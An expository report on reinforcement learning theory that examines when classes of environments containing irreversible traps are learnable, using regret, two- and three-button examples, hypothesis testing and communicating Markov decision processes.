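# When classes of environments containing irreversible traps can still be learned

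## What is a trap, and what does it mean to learn a class of environments?

Reinforcement learning studies how an agent can learn to act well in an unknown environment. The agent takes an action, observes the result, receives a numerical reward, and continues from there. Most of the mathematical theory assumes, in some form, that a bad action loses the agent only some reward and time. Under that assumption, there are algorithms whose average loss shrinks towards zero the longer the agent acts.

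Some actions cannot be undone. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives the examples of spaceships, surgery and rescue work, where one error may be fatal and a simulation may not match the real world closely enough for the agent to make its errors there instead. An agent that does not know which of its actions are ruinous may have no way to find out except by taking one, so no algorithm can guarantee small losses in every environment. But an algorithm can guarantee small losses in some restricted classes of environments, including some with many ways to cause irreversible ruin. Which classes these are depends a good deal on how losses are counted.

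### Agents, environments and policies

At each time step t, the agent chooses an action from a finite set, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward between 0 and 1. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that takes any history and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible next action. An environment is a rule that takes any history and the latest action and gives a probability for each possible observation and reward.

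*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) works at this level of generality and gives the example of a robot. The robot's actions are motor commands, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal. The definition of an environment allows the reward at step 1,000 to depend on what the agent did at step 1, so an early action can do permanent damage.

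Much of the literature uses a narrower model, the Markov decision process. The environment is always in one of several states, the agent can see which, and the next state depends only on the present state and the action. The multi-armed bandit is narrower still, with only one state. It is like a row of slot machines, each with its own fixed distribution of payouts, where no pull affects any later pull. No action in a bandit can do permanent damage, but this becomes possible with just two states.

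The agent starts with a hypothesis class, the set of environments for which it must be prepared. The theory assumes that the true environment is in this class. Leike considers that a weak assumption if the class is large, such as the class of all environments that a computer program could generate. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of a research programme on the mathematics of agents, objects that the real world contains other agents as complicated as the learner, and that no agent can include a full model of such a world among its hypotheses. This objection is serious for applications, but the difficulty with irreversible actions arises even when the class is very small and contains the true environment.

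### Horizon, discounting and regret

How much a mistake matters depends on how long the agent will live with it. The simplest way to set that length of time is a horizon of T steps, after which rewards no longer count. The other common way is discounting, which gives the reward at step t the weight γ^(t−1). The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ), which serves as the agent's effective lifetime. A discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to 100 steps and one of 0.999 to 1,000. Leike instead measures the effective horizon as the number of steps after which only a chosen small fraction of the total weight remains. With γ = 0.99 and a fraction of one per cent, that number is 459. For any fixed fraction, the two measures grow nearly in proportion as γ approaches 1, so the choice between them matters little.

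*An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, a beginner's text, uses the example of a bird that steps on levers to get seeds. A famished bird, interested only in the next few seeds, may stay on a poor lever forever because it cannot risk going hungry while it tries the others. A bird that does not know when it will die still has reason to value near seeds above distant ones, but if its horizon is long, it can spend some steps trying other levers. Ten wasted steps are a tenth of a life of 100 steps but a thousandth of a life of 10,000. Theorists therefore study what happens as the horizon grows, because if an agent cannot learn its environment even then, the failure is not due to impatience.

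The measure of failure is regret. For a policy π in an environment μ over T steps,

Reg_T(π, μ) = max over π′ of E[r₁ + … + r_T under π′ in μ] − E[r₁ + … + r_T under π in μ],

where E stands for the expected value. The first term is what the best policy for μ would earn, and someone who knew μ completely could have written that policy. Regret is therefore the price of ignorance, in units of reward. It is never negative and never more than T. In the discounted version Kosoy multiplies the weighted sum of rewards by 1 − γ, which keeps regret between 0 and 1 and lets one read it as a loss per step.

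Regret is sublinear if Reg_T/T tends to zero as T grows (in the discounted version, if the loss per step tends to zero as γ approaches 1). For example, a regret of √T is sublinear. It is 100 over 10,000 steps and 1,000 over a million, so the loss per step falls from 0.01 to 0.001. A regret of T/100 is linear, because the loss per step stays at 0.01 however long the agent runs. Requiring zero regret would be too strict, since even in a bandit with k arms, as Leike notes, the worst-case regret is at least of the order of √(kT). Well-known bandit algorithms do achieve sublinear regret.

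### When a class is learnable

A hypothesis class is learnable if there is a family of policies π₁, π₂, π₃, …, one for each horizon, such that for every environment μ in the class

Reg_T(π_T, μ)/T → 0 as T → ∞.

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, an expository essay, states the same definition with one policy for each discount factor. These policies need not be similar, so an agent with 100 steps ahead of it may explore for ten of them, and an agent with a million may explore for a thousand.

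The definition requires the loss to vanish in each environment separately, so a good average over the class is not enough. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* justifies this by noting that we only ever observe one universe, so doing well on average over a large ensemble of possible universes gives no assurance about ours. However, the loss can vanish at different speeds in different environments. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* notes that, as a result, a countable class is learnable if every finite subset of it is. To see why, list the environments as μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on. For each n, some family learns the first n environments, and once T is large enough, its loss per step is below 1/n in all of them. An agent can thus prepare for more of the list as its horizon grows, so that its loss per step vanishes in every environment.

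A class with a single member is always learnable, because the family can consist of the best policies for that member. The agent knows where the environment's fatal actions are and avoids them, however many there are. Only a class with two or more environments can therefore be unlearnable, and a class of three can be unlearnable even when every pair of them is learnable.

### Two buttons

The standard example has two environments, X and Y, and two buttons, A and B. In X, pressing A at the first step gives a reward of 1 at every step, and pressing B gives a reward of 0 at every step, whatever the agent does afterwards. In Y, the buttons' effects are swapped. Leike takes the example from a 2005 book by Marcus Hutter and calls the two outcomes heaven and hell.

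Before the first press the agent has seen nothing, so a policy cannot act differently in X and in Y at that moment. After the first press nothing it does makes any difference. The only thing about a policy that matters is therefore the probability p with which it presses A first. The best policy earns T in either environment. A policy with probability p earns pT on average in X and (1 − p)T in Y. Hence

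Reg_T(π, X) = (1 − p)T and Reg_T(π, Y) = pT.

The two regrets add up to T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more. The worst-case regret per step is therefore at least 1/2 at every horizon, and choosing by a fair coin flip achieves exactly 1/2. Tuning the policy to the horizon does not help, because learnability would require p_T, the probability used at horizon T, to tend to 1 for X and to 0 for Y. With discounting, the losses per step are 1 − p and p for every γ, so raising γ does not help either.

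After one press, the agent knows with certainty which environment it is in, but in the bad case it can no longer do anything with that knowledge. So the agent does not fail here for lack of information in any ordinary sense.

In a version where presses have no permanent effect, each press of A earns a reward of 1 in X and 0 in Y, and each press of B earns 0 in X and 1 in Y. The agent can press A once and switch to B if it gets no reward. Its regret is then 0 in X and 1 in Y, at any horizon. The first press gives the agent the same information as before.

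The argument also works for traps milder than hell. If the bad button led to a permanent reward of 0.9 instead of 0, the worst-case regret would be at least T/20, which is smaller but still linear. In Kosoy's version of the example, the agent keeps its reward of 1 only while it continues to choose the good action, and it can still fall into the trap at any later step. The same reasoning applies to that version and to the pair of sink states in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. Any class that contains such a pair of environments is unlearnable, including the class of all computable environments.

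Without a guarantee, an agent has to bet, and whether the bet is good depends on the probabilities it started with. An agent that thinks X is nine times as likely as Y seems right to press A and accept a one-in-ten chance of ruin, and some would say it is unreasonable to demand a guarantee. Asking which classes are learnable means asking when an agent can avoid depending on its starting probabilities, at least in the long run.

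### A policy for each horizon, or one policy for all time

The definition of learnability allows the agent to know its horizon in advance. Kosoy's algorithm uses this knowledge, since its parameters depend on the discount factor. Kosoy states that it is not an "anytime" algorithm, one that works without being told how long it will run. A more demanding goal is a self-optimizing policy, a single policy with no built-in horizon that reaches the optimal long-run average reward in every environment of the class.

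A small change to the two buttons makes the class learnable even though the trap remains. Suppose the agent may wait before pressing, at a reward of 0 per step, and that on each waiting step a lamp independently shows the letter of the good button with probability 0.6 and that of the bad button with probability 0.4. An agent with horizon T can wait for n steps and then press the button whose letter has come up more often. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average strays from its expected value, the majority is wrong with probability at most e^(−n/50). If the agent waits for n = 50 ln T steps, this probability is at most 1/T, and the regret in either environment is at most about 50 ln T + 1. That is roughly 460 for a horizon of 10,000 and 690 for a horizon of a million.

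This class has no self-optimizing policy. A policy that never presses A in X earns nothing there. A policy that sometimes presses A in X does so after some finite run of lamp signals, and any finite run that can occur in X can also occur in Y, though its probability may differ. Such a policy therefore has a fixed positive probability q of pressing A in Y, and its regret in Y is at least qT once T is large. The family of policies tuned to the horizon avoids this because its probability of error can shrink as T grows, while a single policy's probability of error in Y stays at or above q however large T becomes.

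At least when the environments have finitely many states, a class that has a self-optimizing policy is also learnable, because an agent can use that policy at every horizon. Learnability is the weaker property, so proving that a class is not learnable is a stronger result than proving that it has no self-optimizing policy.

### What makes an action a trap

An agent has fallen into a trap when it can no longer get back to the rewards it could have had. An irreversible action is not always a trap. In the two-button example, pressing A in X is as irreversible as pressing B, but nobody would call it a trap. An agent in a trap may also still be able to move freely among many states, as long as none of them leads back to those rewards.

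What counts is the loss of attainable value. Kosoy first describes a trap informally, as a state that forces regret to grow at least linearly once the agent has reached it, and then gives an exact definition for Markov decision processes with finitely many states. Let V(s, γ) be the highest discounted reward per step that any policy can obtain from state s, and let Q(s, a, γ) be the highest that any policy can obtain after taking action a in s. As γ approaches 1 these quantities have limits, V⁰(s) and Q⁰(s, a). Temporary costs drop out in the limit, and what remains is the best attainable long-run average reward. The actions that preserve long-run value in state s are

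A⁰(s) = the set of actions a for which Q⁰(s, a) is highest.

Actions in this set are safe, and all others are traps. At the start of environment X, the long-run value is 1. Q⁰ is 1 for button A and 0 for button B, so B is a trap.

Since V and Q are expected values, the definition covers the risk of loss as well as certain loss. Suppose an action has a 1 per cent chance of leading to permanent zero reward and a 99 per cent chance of leading to permanent full reward, so its Q⁰ is 0.99. It is a trap if another action would secure the full reward without the risk. If every available action carries the same risk, none of them is a trap, even though the agent may still end up with zero reward permanently. Every state has at least one safe action, because among finitely many actions at least one must have the highest Q⁰. In hell, every action is safe because the value is already zero and no action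 can lower it.

An end that no policy can avoid is not a trap either. Suppose that the universe eventually runs down and every policy earns nothing from then on. The best attainable long-run average reward is then 0 both before and after any action, so no action lowers it. This classification is sensible for the final state, but less so for what happens earlier. Consider an environment that pays 1 per step for a million steps and then nothing forever, with a button that stops the payments at once. Under the limiting definition, the button is safe because the long-run average is 0 whether or not the agent presses it. An agent with a horizon of 1,000 steps would lose all its reward by pressing the button at the start. With a horizon of 100 million steps, it would lose an average of 0.01 units of reward per step.

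An action can also be harmless in the limit but do serious harm in a short life. If an action shuts the agent out of all reward for 500 steps and then restores everything, the agent loses half of a life of 1,000 steps, but only one two-thousandth of a life of a million. Kosoy bounds the per-step loss from a non-fatal error of this sort by roughly (1 − γ) times a number that reflects how steeply the optimal value changes with the discount factor γ. For a fixed environment the bound goes to zero as γ approaches 1, but for any given γ it may be large.

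At a fixed horizon, whether an action is a trap is a matter of degree. A trap forfeits a substantial part of the value available within that horizon, and we have to choose how much counts as substantial. The limiting definition draws a sharp line by letting the horizon grow without end. Computer scientists similarly classify algorithms by how running time grows with input size, although every input anyone will actually run is finite. The limiting definition is a reasonable place to start, but an agent with a finite lifetime may care about losses that are harmless under that definition.

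### Counting from the first step, or from wherever the agent now stands

Regret, as defined above, starts the count at the first step, so the cost of a ruinous press stays in the total for good. A good deal of the theory uses a different standard. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, fix a discount function and look at the history h_t that the policy π has itself produced by step t. They compare the value of carrying on with π from there with the value of the best possible continuation from the same point, and they call the policy strongly asymptotically optimal for a class if

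V*(h_t) − V^π(h_t) → 0 as t → ∞

in every environment of the class. In the weak version only the average of this gap over time must tend to zero, which leaves room for infinitely many bad mistakes provided that they become rare enough. (Even so, Lattimore and Hutter prove that no policy meets the strong version for all computable deterministic environments under a computable discount function.)

In the two-button example, a policy that presses A in environment Y ends up in hell. From the second step on, its continuation and the best possible continuation are both worth 0, so there is no gap between them. The policy is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal in Y, as it is in X, and the same is true of the policy that always presses B. Both policies solve the two-button problem by this standard, but no policy can solve it by the standard of regret.

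Lattimore and Hutter themselves point out that an agent that led itself into a hell it could not escape would count as optimal, because its policy would then coincide with the optimal one. They think this seems an unavoidable consequence of learning in environments where the agent cannot always get back to where it was. They add that the then popular PAC ("probably approximately correct") algorithms, which limit the number of steps on which an agent acts far from optimally, have the same defect.

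Leike goes further and argues that asymptotic optimality pushes the agent the wrong way: "Either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal." Suppose an agent earns 1/2 per step outside a closed door. The door leads to a permanent reward of 1 in one environment and a permanent reward of 0 in another, and the agent can find out which it is in only by going through. If it stays outside for ever, it remains 1/2 per step below the optimum in the first environment, so it is not asymptotically optimal. If it goes through, no policy could do better from then on in either environment, so asymptotic optimality requires it to go through. Staying outside for T steps gives regret T/2 in the first environment, and going through at once gives regret T/2 in the second, so regret favors neither choice and the class is unlearnable.

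Thompson sampling is an example of this divergence. The agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. Leike proves that in any countable class the expected gap between the value of Thompson sampling and the optimal value tends to zero. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) gives this result, but also notes in its section on regret that the worst-case regret in general classes is linear, because the agent can fall into a trap and be unable to recover.

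Episodic learning similarly limits the regret a trap can cause. It divides time into episodes, and either the environment returns to its initial state after each one, or each episode's regret compares the agent with a policy that acted as the agent did in all earlier episodes and acts optimally only in the current one. Kosoy observes that falling into a trap is not fatal under the second arrangement, because the comparison policy starts later episodes in the same trap. With two buttons and episodes of L steps, an agent that presses the wrong button at the start has a total regret of L, however many episodes follow. Kosoy adds that the algorithms with sublinear regret of this kind over sufficiently general classes eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they never completely stop exploring at random.

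Low regret does not imply strong asymptotic optimality either. In Leike's example, a bandit has one arm that always gives reward 1 and another that always gives 0, and the policy pulls the bad arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. It does this only 20 times in the first million steps, so its regret is tiny. But at each of those steps the policy's value is at least 1 − γ below the optimum, and these steps recur forever, so the gap does not tend to zero. Strong asymptotic optimality therefore rules out recurring lapses even when they have no lasting effect, though it allows a single fatal error at the start.

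Unless another standard is named, "regret" in this report means regret counted from the first step, and a class is "learnable" if some family of policies, one for each horizon, makes this regret sublinear in every environment of the class. The report uses this standard because a criterion under which hell is as good as heaven once the agent is inside cannot distinguish classes in which an agent can avoid the traps from classes in which it cannot.

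## Why can a few environments be unlearnable together?

The two-button problem arises only when a single policy has to work in both X and Y. Learnability is therefore a property of the class, and a class can be unlearnable even when each environment in it is learnable on its own.

### One environment on its own

A class of one environment is learnable because there is always a best policy for that environment, and the agent can follow it. With T steps and finitely many actions and observations, only finitely many deterministic policies differ within the horizon, so one of them gets the most reward. With discounting there are infinitely many, but two policies that agree for many steps at the start get almost the same reward. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* uses this to prove that a best policy still exists.

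*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an essay on agents that can hand a decision to an adviser, notes that the policy may have to vary with the horizon, because even a single environment may have no fixed policy with sublinear regret. For example, suppose the agent can press a button only once. It earns nothing until then, and pressing at step t earns 1 − 1/t on every later step. With a horizon of T steps, the best time to press is near √T, so with 10,000 steps the agent should press at step 100, for a total of 9,801. A policy that always presses at step 100 loses nearly 0.01 per step relative to the best plan when the horizon is long, and a policy that never presses earns nothing.

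If a family of policies learns a class of environments, it also learns every subset of that class, so removing environments cannot make a learnable class unlearnable, though adding one may.

### Before the observations differ

The probability of a history is the product of the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each observation and reward. Suppose two environments μ and ν give the same probabilities until the agent does something that reveals a difference. Up to that point, each history has the same probability in both environments, and so does each action the agent might take next.

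Call a plan for acting up to and including the revealing action an opening. (If the plan never reveals anything, the opening lasts for the whole horizon.) For an opening u, let ℓ_μ(u) be the loss per step that the agent suffers in μ even if it plays perfectly after u, and define ℓ_ν(u) in the same way. A policy follows each opening with the same probability in both environments, so

(Reg_T(π, μ) + Reg_T(π, ν))/T ≥ min over u of [ℓ_μ(u) + ℓ_ν(u)].

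If the pair is learnable, the left side tends to zero for some family of policies, so the right side must too. This means that a single course of action must lose little reward in both environments until the agent can tell them apart. This condition is also sufficient if the difference between the environments is unmistakable once it appears. The agent follows this shared course of action until it sees which environment it is in, then continues with the best policy for that environment.

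With only buttons A and B, the agent has two possible first moves, and for each move the losses in the two environments add up to 1. Now add a third button, C, which shows the agent whether A or B is good. If using C takes ten steps of a life of T steps, the loss per step is 10/T in either environment, and the pair becomes learnable. If using C instead lowers every later reward by 0.05, the pair remains unlearnable because the agent cannot get its worst-case loss per step below 0.05. The agent needs a way to get the information whose loss per step becomes negligible over a long life.

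*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that an action can trigger a trap in some environments but be necessary for a good result in others. If no observation can distinguish these environments before the action is taken, no agent can guarantee a good result in all of them. The agent's initial knowledge therefore limits what it can guarantee.

### Noisy observations

Often the same observations occur in two environments and only their frequencies differ, as with the lamp that shows the letter of the good button with probability 0.6. The agent then never becomes certain, so its success depends on how much evidence it can collect before it has to commit.

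Statisticians call this problem simple binary hypothesis testing. A sample comes from one of two known distributions, p or q, and a test has to decide which. It can choose q when p is true, or p when q is true. Write ρ for the sum of √(p(x)q(x)) over all possible observations x. This number is 1 if the distributions are the same, and it falls as they move apart. After n independent observations, the smallest possible sum of the two error probabilities lies between two bounds:

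½ρ^(2n) ≤ smallest sum of errors ≤ ρ^n.

For the best test, the sum of errors equals the total, over all possible samples, of the smaller of each sample's two probabilities. The upper bound holds because the smaller of two numbers is at most the square root of their product, and the lower bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

The quantity 1 − ρ is the squared Hellinger distance between p and q, up to a conventional factor of 2. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) gives the standard result that the number of observations needed to bring the sum of errors below 1/10 is on the order of one divided by this squared distance. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) extends the result to cases where the two permitted errors differ, for example because one mistake is much worse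 than the other.

For the lamp, ρ² is 0.96. The bounds imply that the agent needs at least 40 flashes to bring the sum of errors below 1/10, and that 113 are enough. If the lamp showed the right letter with probability 0.51 instead of 0.6, the agent would need at least 4,000.

The agent's choice of button is such a test, with a fatal outcome if it errs. If the agent waits for n flashes and then presses, its regrets in X and Y add up to at least

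2n + ½(0.96)^n (T − n).

An agent that waits for the same number of flashes at every horizon therefore has linear regret in at least one of the two environments. The waiting time must grow without limit as T grows, but it can grow as slowly as we like. As long as n/T tends to zero, the average loss per step from waiting and the probability of error both vanish. So if waiting does no lasting harm, any fixed difference in frequencies, however small, makes such a pair learnable.

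A temporary difference in observations is not enough to make the environments learnable together. Suppose the lamp goes out permanently after 20 flashes. The sum of errors is then at least 0.22 however long the agent waits, so its worst-case loss per step is at least 0.11 at every horizon.

These calculations assume that the agent knows the lamp's odds. Suppose instead that up to a sixth of the flashes may come from another source, which can show anything. In X, genuine flashes showing A would then make up 5/6 × 0.6 = 1/2 of all flashes, and the flashes from the other source might all show B. In Y the reverse might happen. Each letter would then have probability 1/2 in both environments, so the agent could not use the lamp to distinguish them. A class that includes these two versions is unlearnable, although the class with only the two original lamps is learnable.

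Vallinayagam and colleagues show that milder contamination, up to the order of the squared Hellinger distance, leaves the required number of observations about the same. *Robust hypothesis testing and distribution estimation in Hellinger distance* (2020) gives a test that tolerates small errors in the assumed distributions and needs at most a constant factor more observations. Beyond that range, Vallinayagam and colleagues find that for some pairs of distributions, a test designed for slightly too little contamination does about as badly as guessing in large samples, with its two worst-case errors adding up to nearly 1.

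### Three buttons

We cannot establish whether a finite class is learnable by checking its environments two at a time, as the following example shows.

There are three buttons and three environments, and the agent must press one button at the first step. In environment i, button i gives a reward of 0 forever, and either of the other two gives 1 forever. If the agent has to prepare only for environments 1 and 2, it presses button 3 and has no regret in either. The same holds for the other two pairs, so every pair is learnable.

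Now suppose the agent needs one policy for all three environments. Any policy presses the buttons with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, which add up to 1, and its regret in environment i is pᵢT. The three regrets add up to T, so at least one is T/3 or more. The worst-case regret per step is therefore at least 1/3 at every horizon, and picking a button uniformly at random achieves exactly 1/3.

Each of the three environments has two good buttons, so no single button is necessary for a good result in any of them. Any two environments share a good button, but no button is good in all three. The condition in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that an action be ruinous in some environments and necessary in others, is enough to rule out a guarantee, but this example shows that a class can be unlearnable without it.

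With N buttons and N environments of the same kind, any N − 1 of the environments are learnable together, but all N together force a loss of 1/N. So checking every group of some fixed size is not enough to establish learnability either. This example is consistent with the theorem in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* that a countable class is learnable if all its finite subsets are, because the full set of N environments is one of those finite subsets.

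### Why randomizing does not rescue a finite class

With three buttons, a deterministic policy loses everything in one environment, while the uniformly random policy loses only a third in each. Randomizing improves the worst case here, but in any finite class it can make the loss vanish only if deterministic policies can too.

If a random policy π has regret below ε in each of N environments μ₁, …, μ_N, then some deterministic policy has total regret below Nε across them.

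To prove this, imagine that the agent makes all its random choices before the first step, one for every history it might encounter, and then acts on them. This changes none of the probabilities. The random policy is thus a mixture of deterministic policies d, and its regret in each environment is the average of theirs:

Reg(π, μᵢ) = E_d[Reg(d, μᵢ)].

Adding up over the N environments gives

E_d[Reg(d, μ₁) + … + Reg(d, μ_N)] = Reg(π, μ₁) + … + Reg(π, μ_N) < Nε.

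If every deterministic policy in the mixture had total regret of Nε or more, the average would be at least Nε. So at least one of them has total regret below Nε. Regret is never negative, so this policy has regret below Nε in each environment.

The *proof section to an introduction to reinforcement learning* uses the same kind of mixture to show that a single environment has a deterministic optimal policy. It calls the mixture countable, which is wrong for a policy that keeps randomizing forever, but the argument relies only on averaging, which also works for uncountable mixtures.

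For a class of fixed size N, Nε tends to zero whenever ε does, so a finite class is learnable exactly when a family of deterministic policies learns it. Randomizing can still reduce a loss that does not vanish, by a factor of up to N. The example with N buttons attains this factor, since the random policy loses 1/N everywhere and every deterministic policy loses 1 somewhere. The same factor of N appears when Kosoy turns a bound on the average regret over N hypotheses into a bound for each of them.

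### A coin inside the environment

The number of traps also depends on what we count as a hypothesis. If we replace X and Y with a single environment Z, in which a fair coin decides which of the two buttons is good, each button leads to a permanent reward of 1 with probability 1/2 and to a permanent reward of 0 otherwise. The best attainable long-run average reward is 1/2 before the press and still 1/2 in expectation after pressing either button, so neither button is a trap. Every policy earns T/2 on average and has a regret of 0, so the class containing only Z is learnable.

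The agent is no safer than before. If it considers X and Y equally likely, it expects the same histories, with the same probabilities, as an agent in Z, including an even chance of ending up in hell. But regret compares the agent with someone who knows which button is good when X and Y are separate hypotheses, and with someone who knows only that the coin is fair when Z is the only hypothesis.

Vanessa Kosoy has concluded that whether an action is a trap depends on how we divide uncertainty between the agent's ignorance and chance in the world. The probabilities of the histories do not determine this division. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* merges a heaven-and-hell environment and its opposite with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, and treats the result as one environment with its own best policy. In that environment, the button with the lower chance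 of heaven is a trap, and the other is safe even though it leads to hell 40 per cent of the time.

We can also merge only some of the hypotheses. In the three-button example, a fair coin could choose between environments 1 and 2, with environment 3 kept as a separate hypothesis. In the merged environment, button 3 is always good, and buttons 1 and 2 each lose half the reward on average. The agent minimizes its worst-case loss by pressing button 3 with probability 1/3, but it still loses an average of 1/3 per step in both the merged environment and environment 3. If a fair draw chooses among all three environments, every button is good with probability 2/3, so no policy has any regret.

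We can make any class learnable by assigning probabilities to its members and merging them into one environment. So a proof of learnability means little unless the separate hypotheses represent things the agent could in principle have known. If someone has already tossed the coin and covered it, two hypotheses seem better, because the agent could have seen how it fell. If the outcome depends on whether an atom decays after the press, one hypothesis seems better.

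## Is it enough, or necessary, that mistakes can be undone?

In every unlearnable class discussed so far, the agent could permanently lose reward before it had learned to avoid this. The usual remedy is to consider only environments where the agent can recover from any mistake. This restriction helps a lot, but it isn't quite enough to make a class learnable, and it isn't necessary, since some learnable classes violate it.

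### Communicating processes and the diameter

Bartlett and Tewari (2012), in *REGAL*, note that no algorithm can have a regret guarantee for all Markov decision processes, because the agent may be in a state from which it cannot reach the best rewards. Theorists therefore restrict the class of processes they consider. A Markov decision process is communicating if, for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second. No action in such a process is a trap, because the agent can always return to the earlier state and act differently.

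The cost of a mistake depends on how long the way back is. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measure this with the diameter:

D is the largest expected number of steps needed to get from any state s to any different state s′, using the policy with the lowest expected number of steps for each pair.

A process with finitely many states is communicating exactly when D is finite. Their algorithm, UCRL2, estimates all transition probabilities and mean rewards, with a margin of error for each. Among the processes that fit within these margins, it picks the one with the highest attainable average reward and follows the best policy for that process. It recalculates once it has used some action in some state as often as in all earlier rounds together. If the chosen process is too good to be true, following its policy tends to produce the observations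 that correct the estimates. With S states and A actions, the regret after T steps is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

34·D·S·√(A·T·log(T/δ)).

Setting δ = 1/T gives sublinear expected regret in every communicating process with S states and A actions, so the class of all such processes is learnable. (Jaksch and colleagues measure regret against T times the best long-run average, which differs from the best T-step total by an amount of order D at most.)

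The diameter D appears in the bound because a poor action may take the agent to a bad part of the process, and it may then need D steps to return. Some dependence on D is unavoidable. Jaksch and colleagues prove that for any algorithm, once S, A and D are moderately large and T is at least DSA, there is a process with these parameters on which the expected regret is at least 0.015·√(DSAT). If D grows with the horizon as T/(SA), this lower bound becomes 0.015·T, so being able to return is of little use when the time it takes grows in proportion to the horizon. The class is still learnable, because the definition of learnability fixes the environment before letting T grow, but no single rate holds for all communicating processes.

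In any fixed communicating process M, regret can eventually grow as slowly as the logarithm of T. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) derives a coefficient K(M) and shows that, for any algorithm that does well across the class, regret in M eventually grows at least as fast as K(M) log T. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) gives a single algorithm whose regret is K(M) log T, up to smaller terms, in every communicating process M.

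### Places the agent cannot return to, or cannot reach

An agent does not need to be able to return to every state. Bartlett and Tewari give an example with two states. The first gives a reward of 1 − α per step, and one of its actions moves the agent to the second state with probability ε. The second gives a reward of 1 per step, and the agent can never leave it. The diameter is therefore infinite, but the agent has no reason to go back.

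This process is weakly communicating, which means that the agent can travel between any two states in a certain set and eventually leaves all other states for good, whatever it does. The best attainable long-run average reward is the same from every state, so there are no traps here either. Bartlett and Tewari replace the diameter with the span, which is roughly the most extra total reward that a better starting state can bring over a long run. In the example, the span is α/ε. Their regret bound is of order H·S·√(AT), up to logarithmic factors, where H is an upper bound on the span and must be given to the agent. They also proposed a version that does not need H, but Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, report a major flaw in its proof.

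Fruit and colleagues study problems where some of the listed states can never be reached. In a standard test problem with a taxi, for example, 100 of the 500 states are combinations that can never occur. UCRL-type algorithms assume that these unvisited states might give high rewards and keep searching for them, so their regret grows linearly with time. Fruit and colleagues' algorithm, TUCRL, stops searching for new states through an action it has already tried often, but can resume the search later. Its regret after T steps is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

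The theorem for TUCRL assumes that every state the agent can reach communicates with its starting state, although the algorithm is described as able to explore efficiently in any finite Markov decision process. The remaining states "will never be visited by definition", so the process may contain ruinous states, but only ones the agent cannot reach.

Even without traps, uncertainty about which states are reachable makes learning harder. Suppose an action leads to a better state with an unknown probability ε, which may be zero. Fruit and colleagues prove that if an algorithm keeps its regret to a power of log T when ε is zero, it cannot also bring its regret below T/6 within a time polynomial in 1/ε for every positive ε.

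In the general case, called multichain, the agent may settle irrevocably in a worse region. Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, argue that any real system with irrevocable decisions is multichain, and give the example of an agent that descends a slope too steep to climb again. Their algorithm starts from a graph showing which states each action can lead to. It divides the states into regions where the agent can move freely, learns the best average reward in each, and then determines whether to stay or leave, and by which exit. They prove that the estimates converge with probability 1 and that the resulting policies are optimal after a finite time.

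But the data may come from a simulator or from several runs, and they point out that a single run may not cover all the relevant regions. This convergence guarantee concerns the policy the learner ends up with, but for an agent with only one life, losses during learning also matter.

Other work on regret keeps the restriction. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) improves regret bounds for agents that must also respect constraints, but only in weakly communicating processes. *Learning Unknown Markov Decision Processes* (2017) analyses Thompson sampling with a prior that gives probability only to weakly communicating processes whose span is at most H.

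### Recovering rewards instead of states

In a general environment, what happens next may depend on the whole history, so there may be no earlier state to return to. Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, therefore require only that the agent can get back to good rewards. They define two versions of this condition.

An environment is recoverable if, after any history that can occur in it, some policy still attains, with probability 1, the highest upper limit of average reward that was attainable at the start. The upper limit is the highest level the average keeps returning to, even if it drops in between. For example, suppose two doors lead to separate rooms with no exit, and both give a reward of 1 per step. This environment is recoverable, although it is not weakly communicating.

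Value-stability also requires the recovery to be fast. Ryabko and Hutter explain it with two people. B acts optimally from the start, and B's average reward tends to the optimum V*. A takes k steps, possibly all bad, and then realizes what the environment is. The environment is value-stable if, for every ε > 0 and after every such history, A has a policy with

P(B's reward − A's reward over the next n steps > d(k, ε) + nε) ≤ φ(n, ε),

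where d(k, ε)/k → 0 as k grows and the sum of φ(n, ε) over all n is finite. The function d is the cost of catching up, and it must become negligible compared with the time A has wasted. The term nε allows for chance fluctuations, and φ limits the probability of larger ones. Neither d nor φ may depend on what happened during the k steps.

Every communicating process with finitely many states is value-stable, because the expected time to recover does not depend on how long the agent has been making mistakes. (Ryabko and Hutter call these processes "ergodic", but Bartlett and Tewari use that word for a narrower class.) Sequence prediction is also value-stable, because the agent's guesses don't affect what comes next.

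### One policy for a countable class

Ryabko and Hutter's Theorem 3 states that every countable class of value-stable environments has a self-optimizing policy. They had already proved it in an earlier version of the paper, *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence* (2006).

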